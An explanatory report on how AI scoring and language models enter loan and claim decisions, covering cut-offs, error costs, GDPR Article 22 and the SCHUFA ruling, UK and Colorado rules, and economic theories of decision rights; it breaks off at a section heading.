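# Decision rights, thresholds and customer challenges in AI-assisted lending and case handling

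## How a loan application or a claim is decided, and where AI enters

In AI-assisted lending and case handling, organisations use models to score, rank or recommend outcomes for individual people's files. A file may be a loan application, an insurance claim, a request that a health insurer approve a treatment in advance, or a claim for a state benefit. Lenders have used statistics this way for decades. Newer systems can also process documents and draft letters, so an organisation can now put a model at almost any step between the application form and the final letter.

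Several models, a longer list of fixed rules and sometimes a person contribute to the loan refusals that people often attribute to "the algorithm". A customer who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which of these produced it.

### One loan, from form to complaint

Take an applicant who asks a bank for €8,000 over four years to replace a car. (The figures are illustrative, and lenders order the steps differently.)

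The applicant fills in a form, and the bank obtains her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and repayment records. Fixed rules check that the form is complete and reject impossible entries. A model may extract her salary from an uploaded payslip. An employee usually checks the salary only if the payslip is unreadable or doesn't match the form. If the model misreads the salary and nobody catches the error, every later step will rely on the wrong figure.

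The lender then checks her identity and looks for signs of fraud. One model compares her photograph with her passport, and another estimates how closely the application resembles past fraudulent ones. A rule may block any application from a device that has already sent ten others that day. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a European Banking Authority (EBA) factsheet, lists remote identification and fraud detection among banks' uses of AI. In the European Central Bank (ECB) workshops described in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the 13 participating banks reported that expert investigators follow up the alerts their fraud models generate. A fraud alert is unrelated to whether she can afford the loan, and it can delay an applicant with a spotless repayment record.

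A credit model then uses her data to calculate a score, the estimated probability that she will default. Her score is 6%. Here a higher score means more risk, though many lenders rescale the number so that a high score is good. No employee takes part in this step, but people chose the training data and tested the model long before she applied.

The bank also applies policy rules regardless of the score, such as a minimum age, no recent bankruptcy, and repayments below a set share of income. An applicant with an excellent score can fail one of these. She may then blame the AI for the refusal, although checking the rule doesn't require AI.

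If she passes, the bank compares her score with its cut-offs, the scores at which the automatic outcome changes. If the bank automatically approves applicants below 4% and declines those above 10%, her 6% falls in the referral band, the range between two cut-offs in which a case goes to a person. Management chooses the two cut-offs, and that choice determines how many applicants an employee will look at.

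An underwriter, the employee who judges credit applications, opens the file, sees that last year's dip in income was due to parental leave, and approves the loan. A pricing rule or another model then sets the interest rate. If the score had been 12%, the same applicant would have been declined without human review.

Software fills in the notice from a template, or a language model drafts it. The reasons given for a decline have to be what produced it, either a failed policy rule or the inputs that raised the score most. If she thinks the outcome was wrong, she can complain. A model may sort the complaints and a rule sets the deadline for a reply, but an employee will normally have to read hers. For an automatic decline, that employee may be the first person to read anything about her. The ECB found that banks interpret "human in the loop" differently, and that in some cases the human only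 explained the credit decision to a customer who asked.

### Score, recommendation, decision and action

The score, recommendation, decision and action in this sequence are easy to confuse. The 6% is a score. A recommendation is the outcome a system proposes, such as "approve, but for €6,000", before anyone has approved it or it has taken effect. The decision is the step that settles the outcome for the bank, here the underwriter's approval. The action is what the bank does to carry out the decision, here issuing the contract and transferring the money.

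A score becomes a recommendation only when the bank applies its cut-offs. The same 6% score means approval at one bank and refusal at another if their cut-offs differ, so an applicant with an accurate score can still have good grounds to object to how the bank used it. Above 10%, the example bank's recommendation to decline takes effect automatically, without a separate decision. An underwriter who confirms several hundred recommendations a day formally makes each decision but in practice decides very little. Whether the law treats these as human decisions varies by country.

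Actions are taken before a decision less often, but these cases are serious. A benefit agency's payment software might suspend a payment as soon as a case is flagged, even though the caseworker won't review it until the following week. The claimant then goes without the payment before the agency has decided anything. Stopping a benefit is a high-impact action, meaning one that seriously affects a customer's money, rights or access to a service, and a control that covers only the decision would miss it.

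### Wrong declines and wrong approvals

A lender makes a wrong decline when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, and a wrong approval when it accepts one who goes on to default. For claims, the equivalent errors are refusing someone who was entitled and accepting someone who was not.

For loans, "wrong" refers to the outcome, even if the judgment behind the decision was sound. A bank that lends to 100 people, each with an accurately estimated 6% chance of default, should expect about six defaults and cannot know in advance which six.

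If the bank wrongly declines the applicant, it forgoes the profit on one €8,000 loan. Most of the harm falls on her, because she either borrows elsewhere at a higher rate or goes without the car, and perhaps without the job she would have driven to. If the bank wrongly approves her, it can lose a large part of the €8,000, which is usually many times the profit on a good loan of that size. Default also brings her collection letters and a damaged credit record, but the bank's financial loss is larger.

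The two errors also differ in how visible they are. A bank sees wrong approvals as missed payments, but it mostly cannot see wrong declines, because it does not find out whether a person it refused would have repaid. A lender that adjusts its cut-offs only in response to the losses it can observe therefore has a constant incentive to refuse too many people. Competition partly offsets this, since a rival can profit from the good customers the lender turns away.

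### The same sequence for claims

An insurance claim and a benefit claim pass through similar steps, though no step asks whether the customer will repay.

| Step | Insurance claim for a burst pipe | Claim for housing support |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Photographs, repair invoice, policy; a model may estimate the repair cost | Tenancy agreement, income records; a model may extract the figures |
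| Identity and fraud checks | A model scores resemblance to past false claims; an investigator follows up | A model may rank claims for checking; an officer follows up |
| Fixed rules | Policy in force, leak covered, excess and limit | Residence, income and savings conditions; a formula for the amount |
| Judgement by a person | An adjuster assesses cause and cost | A caseworker settles disputed facts, such as who lives in the home |
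| Outcome | Full payment, part payment or refusal | Award or refusal, and later perhaps a reduction or stop |
| Notice and complaint | Letter, then a complaint to the insurer | Letter, then a request for review or an appeal |

Loan applications and claims differ most in entitlement. No applicant has a right to a loan, and a bank may refuse her because of the risk she presents. If a pipe bursts and the policy covers it, the insurer owes the money however risky the customer is. The same holds for a benefit once the claimant meets the conditions.

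Deciding a claim mostly means using evidence to establish the facts. A high score from a fraud model means that the claim resembles earlier claims that turned out to be false. If the claim is for a burst pipe, that score is a reason to send someone to inspect the pipe, but it is not evidence that the pipe is intact. A prediction is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, but an organisation that treats claims the same way ends up refusing people because their claims resemble other people's false ones.

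Evidence and prediction sometimes overlap. Deciding whether an illness will keep a claimant out of work for another year, or whether a treatment is likely to help, is partly a forecast. But the forecast concerns a requirement set by the law or the policy, and medical evidence about the particular person bears directly on it.

Lenders also have different incentives from insurers and benefit agencies. A bank that wrongly declines a good borrower loses a little profit. An insurer that wrongly refuses a valid claim keeps the money, at least until the customer objects, and a benefit agency that does so spends less of its budget. Wrong approvals cost the insurer or the taxpayer money, but a benefit claimant may later have to repay money the agency overpaid her by mistake, after she has spent it on rent.

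A refused borrower can try another bank, but a policyholder can claim only from the insurer that sold her the policy, and a benefit claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. Being able to challenge the outcome therefore matters more in claims than in lending. A challenge is also more likely to succeed, because rechecking the facts can show that a claim was wrongly refused, whereas nobody can prove that a refused borrower would have repaid.

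### Scorecards, machine learning and language-model agents

A statistical scorecard gives each characteristic of an applicant a fixed number of points and adds them up. Behind the points there is usually a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default, each $x$ is a fact about the applicant, such as her number of missed payments, and each $b$ is a weight that the lender estimates from past loans. If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each additional missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$), regardless of the other facts about the applicant. Machine-learning models do not require a missed payment to have the same effect for every applicant. A common type combines hundreds of small decision trees, so the effect can depend on income, length of credit history and many other facts. Such a model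 often predicts better, but it has no single weight for each input, so the lender needs separate tools to estimate how much each one contributed. Both types turn a row of data into a number, whereas a language-model agent takes in and produces text and can operate other software. It can extract figures from a payslip, request a missing page and draft the decision with its reasons. It typically fails by stating something false in fluent prose, and its recommendations are not based on a tested probability unless someone has connected it to a scoring model.

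### How widely lenders use each

The EBA put the share of EU banks that deploy AI at 92%. In his speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), Pedro Machado of the ECB's Supervisory Board put it at more than 85% for the large banks under European supervision. Both figures include banks that use AI only to summarise documents, so they don't help much in showing where AI enters decisions on loans or claims.

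The number is far smaller for credit scoring. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI to score credit, and they made up about 67% of the "significant institutions" (the large banks that the ECB supervises directly) with such systems in production. That implies about 15 banks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the newsletter article on the workshops, reports 110 significant institutions in the supervisory data for 2024, so roughly one in seven had AI credit scoring in production. The same calculation for fraud detection gives about 38 banks, or a third. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has much higher figures, 54% for credit risk modelling and 58% for fraud detection, but its respondents come from around the world and include fintech firms.

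Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB has proposed that such models should generally fall outside the Act's high-risk category. A bank that uses a logistic scorecard could therefore report no AI in its credit scoring and still decline applicants automatically. The one-in-seven figure is best read as a count of newer models, and the share of lenders that automate decisions is probably a good deal larger.

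The workshop banks mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None let a model keep learning after deployment. No bank reported using generative AI to score credit, and the reasons they gave were development time, cost and trustworthiness. They described their credit models as support for human decisions, except for small retail loans, which are "sometimes" automated according to one part of the ECB slides and "often" automated according to another. The banks reported all of this themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

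Language models have spread quickly in the work surrounding credit decisions. The EBA found that 55% of surveyed banks already used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, for example to help call-centre staff or flag suspicious activity. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the UK sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to Legal 500's summary, *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as approving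 customer outcomes or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments.

Automated decision-making in finance extends well beyond that 2%. In the previous survey, 55% of AI use cases already involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption in UK financial services* (2024). A scoring model and a cut-off can decline a loan without an agent. For now, language models seem to work mainly on incoming documents and outgoing messages, while older kinds of model produce the score.

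Any organisation that runs such a sequence has to settle who decides at each step and with what authority. Employees cannot read every file, so it also has to choose which cases go to a person. Finally, it has to settle how a customer can respond to the letter she receives, and whether her response can change the decision.

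## When a decision counts as automated

EU, UK and Colorado law attach extra duties to automated decisions, so a lender or agency has to know which of its decisions count as automated. Most involve both people and software. In the car-loan example, managers chose the cut-offs, a model produced the 6% score, and an underwriter approved the loan.

In the EU and the UK, a decision with serious effects counts as automated if no person took a real part in it. Colorado's new rules apply if software had a real influence on the decision, even if a person also took part. If an underwriter studies the file alongside the software's score, her review therefore exempts the loan decision from the EU and UK rules, but not from Colorado's.

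### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An automatic approval probably qualifies too, because a loan contract is a legal effect.

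The article adds "including profiling" after "automated processing". Profiling means evaluating a person by automated means, for instance to predict their reliability or economic situation. A credit score is a clear example. The word "including" suggests that a decision can qualify without profiling, so decisions made by simple rules may also count.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that it prohibits such decisions even if the individual never invokes it. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person keeps certain rights, including the right to contest the outcome. If the decision uses special category data, such as health,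 ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

The word "solely" is the weak point in Article 22. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the article by having an employee press a button to confirm each decision. The article does not specify how much a person must do, and it does not define "decision".

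### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that supplies scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

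OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. If it was, SCHUFA would have to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The CJEU held that the score is a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", the Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the Court treated the "solely automated" condition as met. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' applications in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore concluded that the score significantly affected OQ, even though another company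 sent the refusal.

The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender could not give her one either, because lenders generally do not know how the bureau calculated the score.

As a result, a bureau in SCHUFA's position may not calculate such scores unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether Germany's law on scoring was a valid authorisation. That court had serious doubts, because the law regulates the use of scores but not their production.

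### The objection that the lender still decides

SCHUFA's defence is partly persuasive, because each lender chooses its own cut-offs. The ruling also makes the legal status of the bureau's calculation depend on how a lender later uses it. If SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks, and one refuses nearly every low scorer while the other gives the score little weight, SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but not the second, and it may not know which bank is which. A commentary published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) likewise found it "less clear" that a score can be a decision, and noted that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

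The gap argument doesn't fully resolve this, because the Court could have treated the lender's refusal as the automated decision and expected the lender to obtain an explanation from the bureau, by contract if necessary.

But that alternative fails once the lender has an employee sign off each refusal. The lender can then say that a human decided, and the bureau can say that it only supplied a number. A low score still leads to refusal in almost every case, yet nobody owes the applicant anything under Article 22. The CJEU called this a risk of circumvention, and it is the best reason for the ruling. The objection shows that the lender also decides, but not that the bureau's score leaves the outcome open. The judgment doesn't clear the lender either, since its refusal may be a second automated decision about the same application.

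The ruling's scope is less certain. The Court did not quantify "draws strongly", and the only benchmark it left is refusal in almost all cases. A bank that feeds the bureau's score into its own model as one of thirty inputs is much harder to classify, and a court would presumably want to know how often a bad bureau score is enough for the bank to refuse an application.

The Court also tied its circumvention argument to situations with three parties. A bank that calculates its own score holds all the information, so the applicant can ask the bank for an explanation. But the bank could still try to avoid Article 22 by giving an employee a token role. The judgment doesn't settle whether an in-house score can itself be a decision.

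### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The second change matters more to lenders because the current exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for a contract. An employee can decide almost any loan application, so an automatic refusal rarely meets that test if "necessary" is read strictly.

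The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have had doubts too. In February 2026 it discussed a first compromise draft that, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

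The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published in November, covers that position's changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. The deletion therefore probably remains in the agreed position, though a law firm's summary is weaker evidence than the text.

The proposal could still return. The Council of the EU will start negotiating with the European Parliament once the Parliament has agreed its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. A Council draft mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records that EU leaders wanted a deal before the end of 2026. The existing Article 22 applies unless the institutions adopt a change.

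### The UK's change from prohibition to permission

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The word "meaningful" excludes an employee who confirms a decision without considering it, a point the EU text leaves to interpretation. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

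The Act also requires the human involvement to come "in the taking of the decision". Under draft guidance published in March by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the person must step in before the organisation applies the decision and while the outcome can still change (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. Spot checks are insufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

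The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as automated if a clerk had that opportunity but never used it. Parliament chose a stricter test for everyone else, although it had this weaker wording available.

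The reform also changed when a UK lender may take a significant decision automatically. Previously, the lender needed one of the three exceptions. Now it may do so with ordinary personal data if it has a lawful basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. It cannot rely on the new "recognised legitimate interest" basis, which covers a list of pre-approved purposes in the public interest. The lender must tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

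The bank declines the car-loan applicant with a score of 12% without human review. In the EU, it must first show that an exception covers the automatic refusal. In the UK, it can refuse her automatically but must then give her the safeguards. These closely resemble an EU customer's rights under the contract and consent exceptions, so the UK reform mostly removes the bank's need to justify automation in advance.

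The stricter rule still applies to special category data. An organisation may not take a significant decision automatically if the decision is based even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions holds. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and a substantial public interest condition also applies. The rule will regularly cover insurers' decisions on claims for income lost through illness, because the medical evidence is health data. A lender could come under it unintentionally, even for an ordinary loan, if its model uses bank statement entries that show payments to a trade union or a clinic.

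It is unclear how far SCHUFA applies under the new UK text. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a comment by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, argued that a UK court would and should take a similar approach, but it discussed the old prohibition. The new text's instruction to consider profiling makes that argument easier to make. If it succeeded, a UK bureau would have to provide safeguards for its scores, whereas a German one needs an exception to calculate them at all. Article 22D also lets a minister settle such disputes by specifying, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

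### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's legislature started from the machine. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Scores, rankings, recommendations and classifications are all outputs in this sense. The duties begin when the output is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means that two things are true:

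- the output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in making the decision, and
- it affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking, recommending or narrowing the options.

A consequential decision concerns access to, eligibility for or payment for something in a listed field, including lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. A decision on price or terms also counts if these are likely to limit access. The Act permits automated decisions, subject to notice requirements and customer rights.

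Exemptions narrow this broad definition. Consequential decisions do not include routine administrative routing, advertising, anti-money-laundering controls or fraud prevention. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, although some duties remain for decisions on financial assistance for patients.

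Much case handling is therefore excluded, including most insurance claims and treatment authorisations, though lending is still covered. Public benefits are also on the list, but the duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a private contractor better than a state agency.

The Act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Act. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a developer's federal suit began in April 2026 as a challenge to the state's earlier AI law, and the US Justice Department intervened in support of the suit. Colorado's attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and examples, so some of the uncertainty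 may be temporary.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to cases where they are likely to give different results. Most of the answers are inferences from the legal texts, not court rulings. The Colorado answers apply only to organisations that are not exempt.

| Case | EU: solely automated, with a significant effect? | UK: no meaningful human involvement, with a significant effect? | Colorado: material influence on a consequential decision? |
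|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk confirms every credit score | Yes for a bureau's score that almost always settles the outcome; probably yes for an in-house score | Yes, if the clerk does not actually assess the cases | Yes |
| Software refuses applicants under a simple rule that a human wrote | Probably yes | Probably no, on the ICO's draft guidance | Probably yes |
| A ranking settles which claims are investigated | Only if selection itself seriously affects the claimant | Only if selection itself seriously affects the claimant | Usually no, if the purpose is to prevent fraud |
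| A person decides from a language model's summary of the file | Probably no | Probably no if the person also checks the file; unclear otherwise | No for a plain summary; possibly yes if it contains an inference |

In the EU, a clerk's involvement is almost irrelevant if a bureau supplied the score, because under SCHUFA the score is already a decision. If the bank produced the score itself, the argument that the decision is automated has to rest on the word "solely" and on the danger of circumvention. A court that worried about banks using a bureau to avoid the rules would probably also worry about them using a clerk to do so. In the UK, the ICO says that human involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. A clerk who reads every file properly may still agree with a good model nearly every time, so agreement alone proves little, and an investigator would need to see what the clerk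 looked at. In Colorado, the Act applies if the score affects the outcome, even if a person reviews the case beforehand. A customer can ask for meaningful human review after a refusal.

Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human makes no decision of its own. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Software that rejects every applicant with a recent bankruptcy would seem to fall into the same category. The draft does count it as a decision when a system weighs a prospective tenant's letting history, payment behaviour and landlord ratings, because the system is evaluating the person.

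The bankruptcy rule is closer to the payment cards, but the distinction gets harder to maintain as rules accumulate. A scorecard is also a set of fixed points and a cut-off that people approved, and nobody would say that those people decided each case. It is also a little odd to say that a person who writes a rule has made the decision, while a person who designs a system has had no meaningful involvement in it. An applicant with a recent bankruptcy gets an automatic refusal either way. EU law seems less likely to exempt such a rule, since the preamble's example is an automatic refusal of credit and the article doesn't require profiling. Colorado's definition doesn't require machine learning, so a rule that classifies applicants and rejects some of them appears to meet it.

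The ranking determines which claims go to an investigator without a person choosing them, so the difficult question in the EU and the UK is whether selection has a serious enough effect. If payments continue while an officer looks at a housing claim, the effect probably isn't serious enough. If selection suspends the payments, the claimant may miss her rent, and the effect is obviously significant. The ICO says the same of a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud. It adds that an organisation that can't tell who is seriously affected should apply the safeguards to everyone. In the EU, the ranking could also count as an automated decision under SCHUFA if investigators refused nearly every claim near the top of it.

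Colorado's fraud exclusion covers the typical case, which is ranking claims for possible fraud. A ranking for another purpose, such as sending complicated claims to senior staff, would also be excluded, as administrative routing, unless it influenced whether people got paid.

A caseworker might decide a benefit claim after reading only a language model's one-page summary of a sixty-page file. She has full authority and makes her own judgment, so the decision is hard to describe as solely automated under Article 22. SCHUFA offers little guidance, because it concerned a credit score that nearly always determined the outcome, whereas a summary may support any outcome. But if the model left out a doctor's letter, the caseworker never considered it. The ICO expects a reviewer to consider the relevant data behind the decision, and a caseworker who never opens the file may not meet that expectation.

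Colorado's legislature expressly excluded tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so long as the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. Language models mix summaries, such as "The claimant reports back pain", with inferences, such as "The claimant's account is inconsistent with the medical evidence", in the same paragraph.

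## Who may propose, approve, carry out and override

When a caseworker decides a claim from a model's summary, she has the power to decide, but the model has already selected what she knows about the claim. Saying only that the human or the system decided leaves out part of this, so it is more precise to break the decision into steps and name who may take each one. A decision right is the recognised power to take one such step: to propose an outcome, approve it, carry it out, override it or monitor the results. This is different from the ability to take the step. An employee whose password opens the payment system can send money, but she has the right to do so only if the bank has given it to her.

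### Why the proposer should not also approve

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain how large companies survive when the people who run them own little of them. They split the decision process into four steps:

- initiation, which means generating a proposal
- ratification, which means choosing the proposals that go ahead
- implementation, which means carrying them out
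- monitoring, which means measuring how the decision-makers perform and rewarding them accordingly

In the car-loan example, the model and the cut-offs produce a proposed decision, the underwriter approves it, the payment software carries it out, and a risk team monitors the results by tracking which loans default.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that organisations separate the two when decision-makers don't bear the main financial consequences of their decisions. A loan officer is in this position because the bank's shareholders lose the money if a borrower defaults. If her bonus depends on how much she lends, she gains from weak loans as well as good ones. If she could also approve her own proposals and report on how they turned out, nobody would be in a position to stop her. The same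 person, who usually knows the case best, can safely propose a decision and carry it out as long as somebody else approves it in between.

Auditors apply the same principle to payments. Fama and Jensen cite the advice that an employee who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments. Someone who did both could pocket a payment and cancel the bill.

Separating these roles takes time and adds to the wage bill, and small firms often do without it. Where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen think it is efficient for them to both manage and control decisions, provided they also own most of the business. A moneylender who lends her own savings, for example, has enough reason to be careful because she bears the losses herself.

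The main reason to separate approval from proposal among people is that their incentives differ. The theory needs adjusting for software because a credit model has no financial incentive, although the company that sells it has an interest in its looking good. A model can also make the same error thousands of times. If it systematically misreads payslips from one employer, a second check that relies on the same extracted salary will confirm every mistake. The approver of a model's proposals therefore mainly needs a separate source of information.

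Fama and Jensen were also concerned with protecting owners rather than customers. Since most of the harm from a wrong decline falls on the applicant, a bank that designed its controls only to protect its shareholders would check approvals carefully and hardly look at declines. This is one reason to treat override as a fifth right. In the four-step scheme, a person who disagrees refuses to ratify. In automated lending, an outcome can take effect without anyone ratifying it, so the bank has to name someone who may depart from the system's recommendation, even after the decision letter has gone out.

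### The person who signs may not be the one who decides

The right to approve a decision doesn't guarantee control over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will rarely do so if the subordinate knows much more about it and their aims are reasonably close.

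In their model, the superior learns enough to judge the options with probability $E$, and the subordinate with probability $e$. An informed superior picks what she prefers. An uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has real authority with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

In lending, the superior could be an underwriter and the subordinate a scoring system. If the system always has a recommendation ($e = 1$) and the underwriter has time to form her own view on only one file in ten ($E = 0.1$), the system's recommendations determine 90% of the outcomes, although she is the named decision-maker on every file.

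In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior does best to accept the proposal, because if she rejected it she might pick something worse. She can therefore defer without being lazy. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority downwards, including overload, urgency and the presence of several superiors. An underwriter with several hundred files a day and a target of answering each within the hour faces both overload and urgency.

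The model assumes that people know either everything or nothing, whereas a real underwriter may notice an odd salary without knowing what it means. Even so, an organisation can use the formula to ask in what share of cases the approver at any given step learns enough to disagree. A more senior title won't raise $E$, but more time or better access to the file might.

Aghion and Tirole also find that delegating authority can produce better-informed proposals, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. The same loss of motivation can affect a person who works with a scoring model, though not the model itself.

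### When to leave the final say with a person

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to this situation. An organisation must give the final say either to an employee or to an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability $E$, and otherwise finds nothing. The employee learns what the options are with a probability that depends on her effort, and if she does, she picks the one she prefers. That option gives the organisation a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible value, where $\alpha$ is 1 if her aims match the organisation's. Whichever of them lacks the final say still makes a recommendation, which takes effect if the other finds nothing.

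Setting the value of the best option at 1, the organisation can expect

$$\text{employee decides: } e_H\alpha + (1-e_H)E \qquad\qquad \text{AI decides: } E + (1-E)\,e_A\,\alpha$$

where $e_H$ and $e_A$ are her chances of finding out when she has the final say and when the AI has it. The central result is that $e_H$ is at least as large as $e_A$. If the AI will usually settle the matter anyway, her work often makes no difference, so she does less of it.

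Take an AI that finds the best option half the time. The employee finds out about the options in 60% of cases if she decides and in 40% if the AI does. If her aims are close to the organisation's ($\alpha = 0.9$), leaving the decision to her is worth 0.74 and leaving it to the AI 0.68. If they are further apart ($\alpha = 0.6$), the figures are 0.56 and 0.62, and the AI should decide. (The numbers are illustrative, but the effort levels are consistent with the model.) In general the AI should have the final say if $E$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. Below that, the AI should have it only if

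$$\frac{1-E}{1-E/\alpha} \;\ge\; \frac{e_H}{e_A}$$

A person should have the final say if she shares the organisation's aims and would investigate noticeably less without it. A bank that pays its underwriters commission on each loan has a weaker case for leaving approvals to them than a bank that pays them a fixed salary.

In the model, a better AI can also leave the organisation worse off, because the employee may reduce her effort by more than the AI's improvement is worth. Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types. A "replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone. An "augmentation" AI advises a person who keeps the final say. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications. An "unreliable" AI has the final say, but the organisation keeps it less accurate than it could be so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic"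 AI advises a person and is biased towards outcomes she dislikes, which gives her a reason to do her own research.

The last two types are hard to defend in lending or benefits. The model counts only the organisation's gain and leaves out the harm to an applicant refused by a system that was deliberately weakened to keep an employee attentive. The basic version also assumes that the AI either finds the organisation's best option or recommends nothing. An extension lets it sometimes recommend a worse option, which is closer to how credit models behave, since they score nearly everyone, including the people they are wrong about. The paper is theoretical and tests none of this on real employees, but it gives a reason to expect that reviewers will check less as the system improves, and that a bank which upgrades its model may have to redesign the reviewer's job at the same time.

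### The roles people hold in consumer lending

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied who does what in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. They found that several people influenced each decision at different stages, although they had expected to find one person facing one machine recommendation.

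Management decides the rules and IT staff build them into the system. A front-desk adviser helps the customer enter her details, and the system returns a traffic-light rating. Green means the adviser should generally approve the application, and red means it should be rejected. If the rating is yellow, the adviser must pass the case to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently of the system. Internal and external auditors check the process afterwards. Loans above about €1 million involve more people.

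The system proposes, the adviser or analyst approves, and audit monitors. Management writes the rules that produce the proposals, a right that the five steps don't show. The adviser also has more influence than her formal role suggests. If she records a customer's parental leave as unemployment, the light may turn red, and the analyst may never see the file.

Staff told the researchers that people make the decisions, and described cases where analysts had departed from the rating in both directions. This is weak evidence that people really have that authority, because the study recorded what experts said about their work and did not measure how often they disagreed with the system. Züger and colleagues also found that employees often misunderstood the system. Some called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An adviser who overestimates the system will presumably hesitate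 to contradict it, particularly if she fears being punished for an individual mistake.

### Five rights for five outcomes

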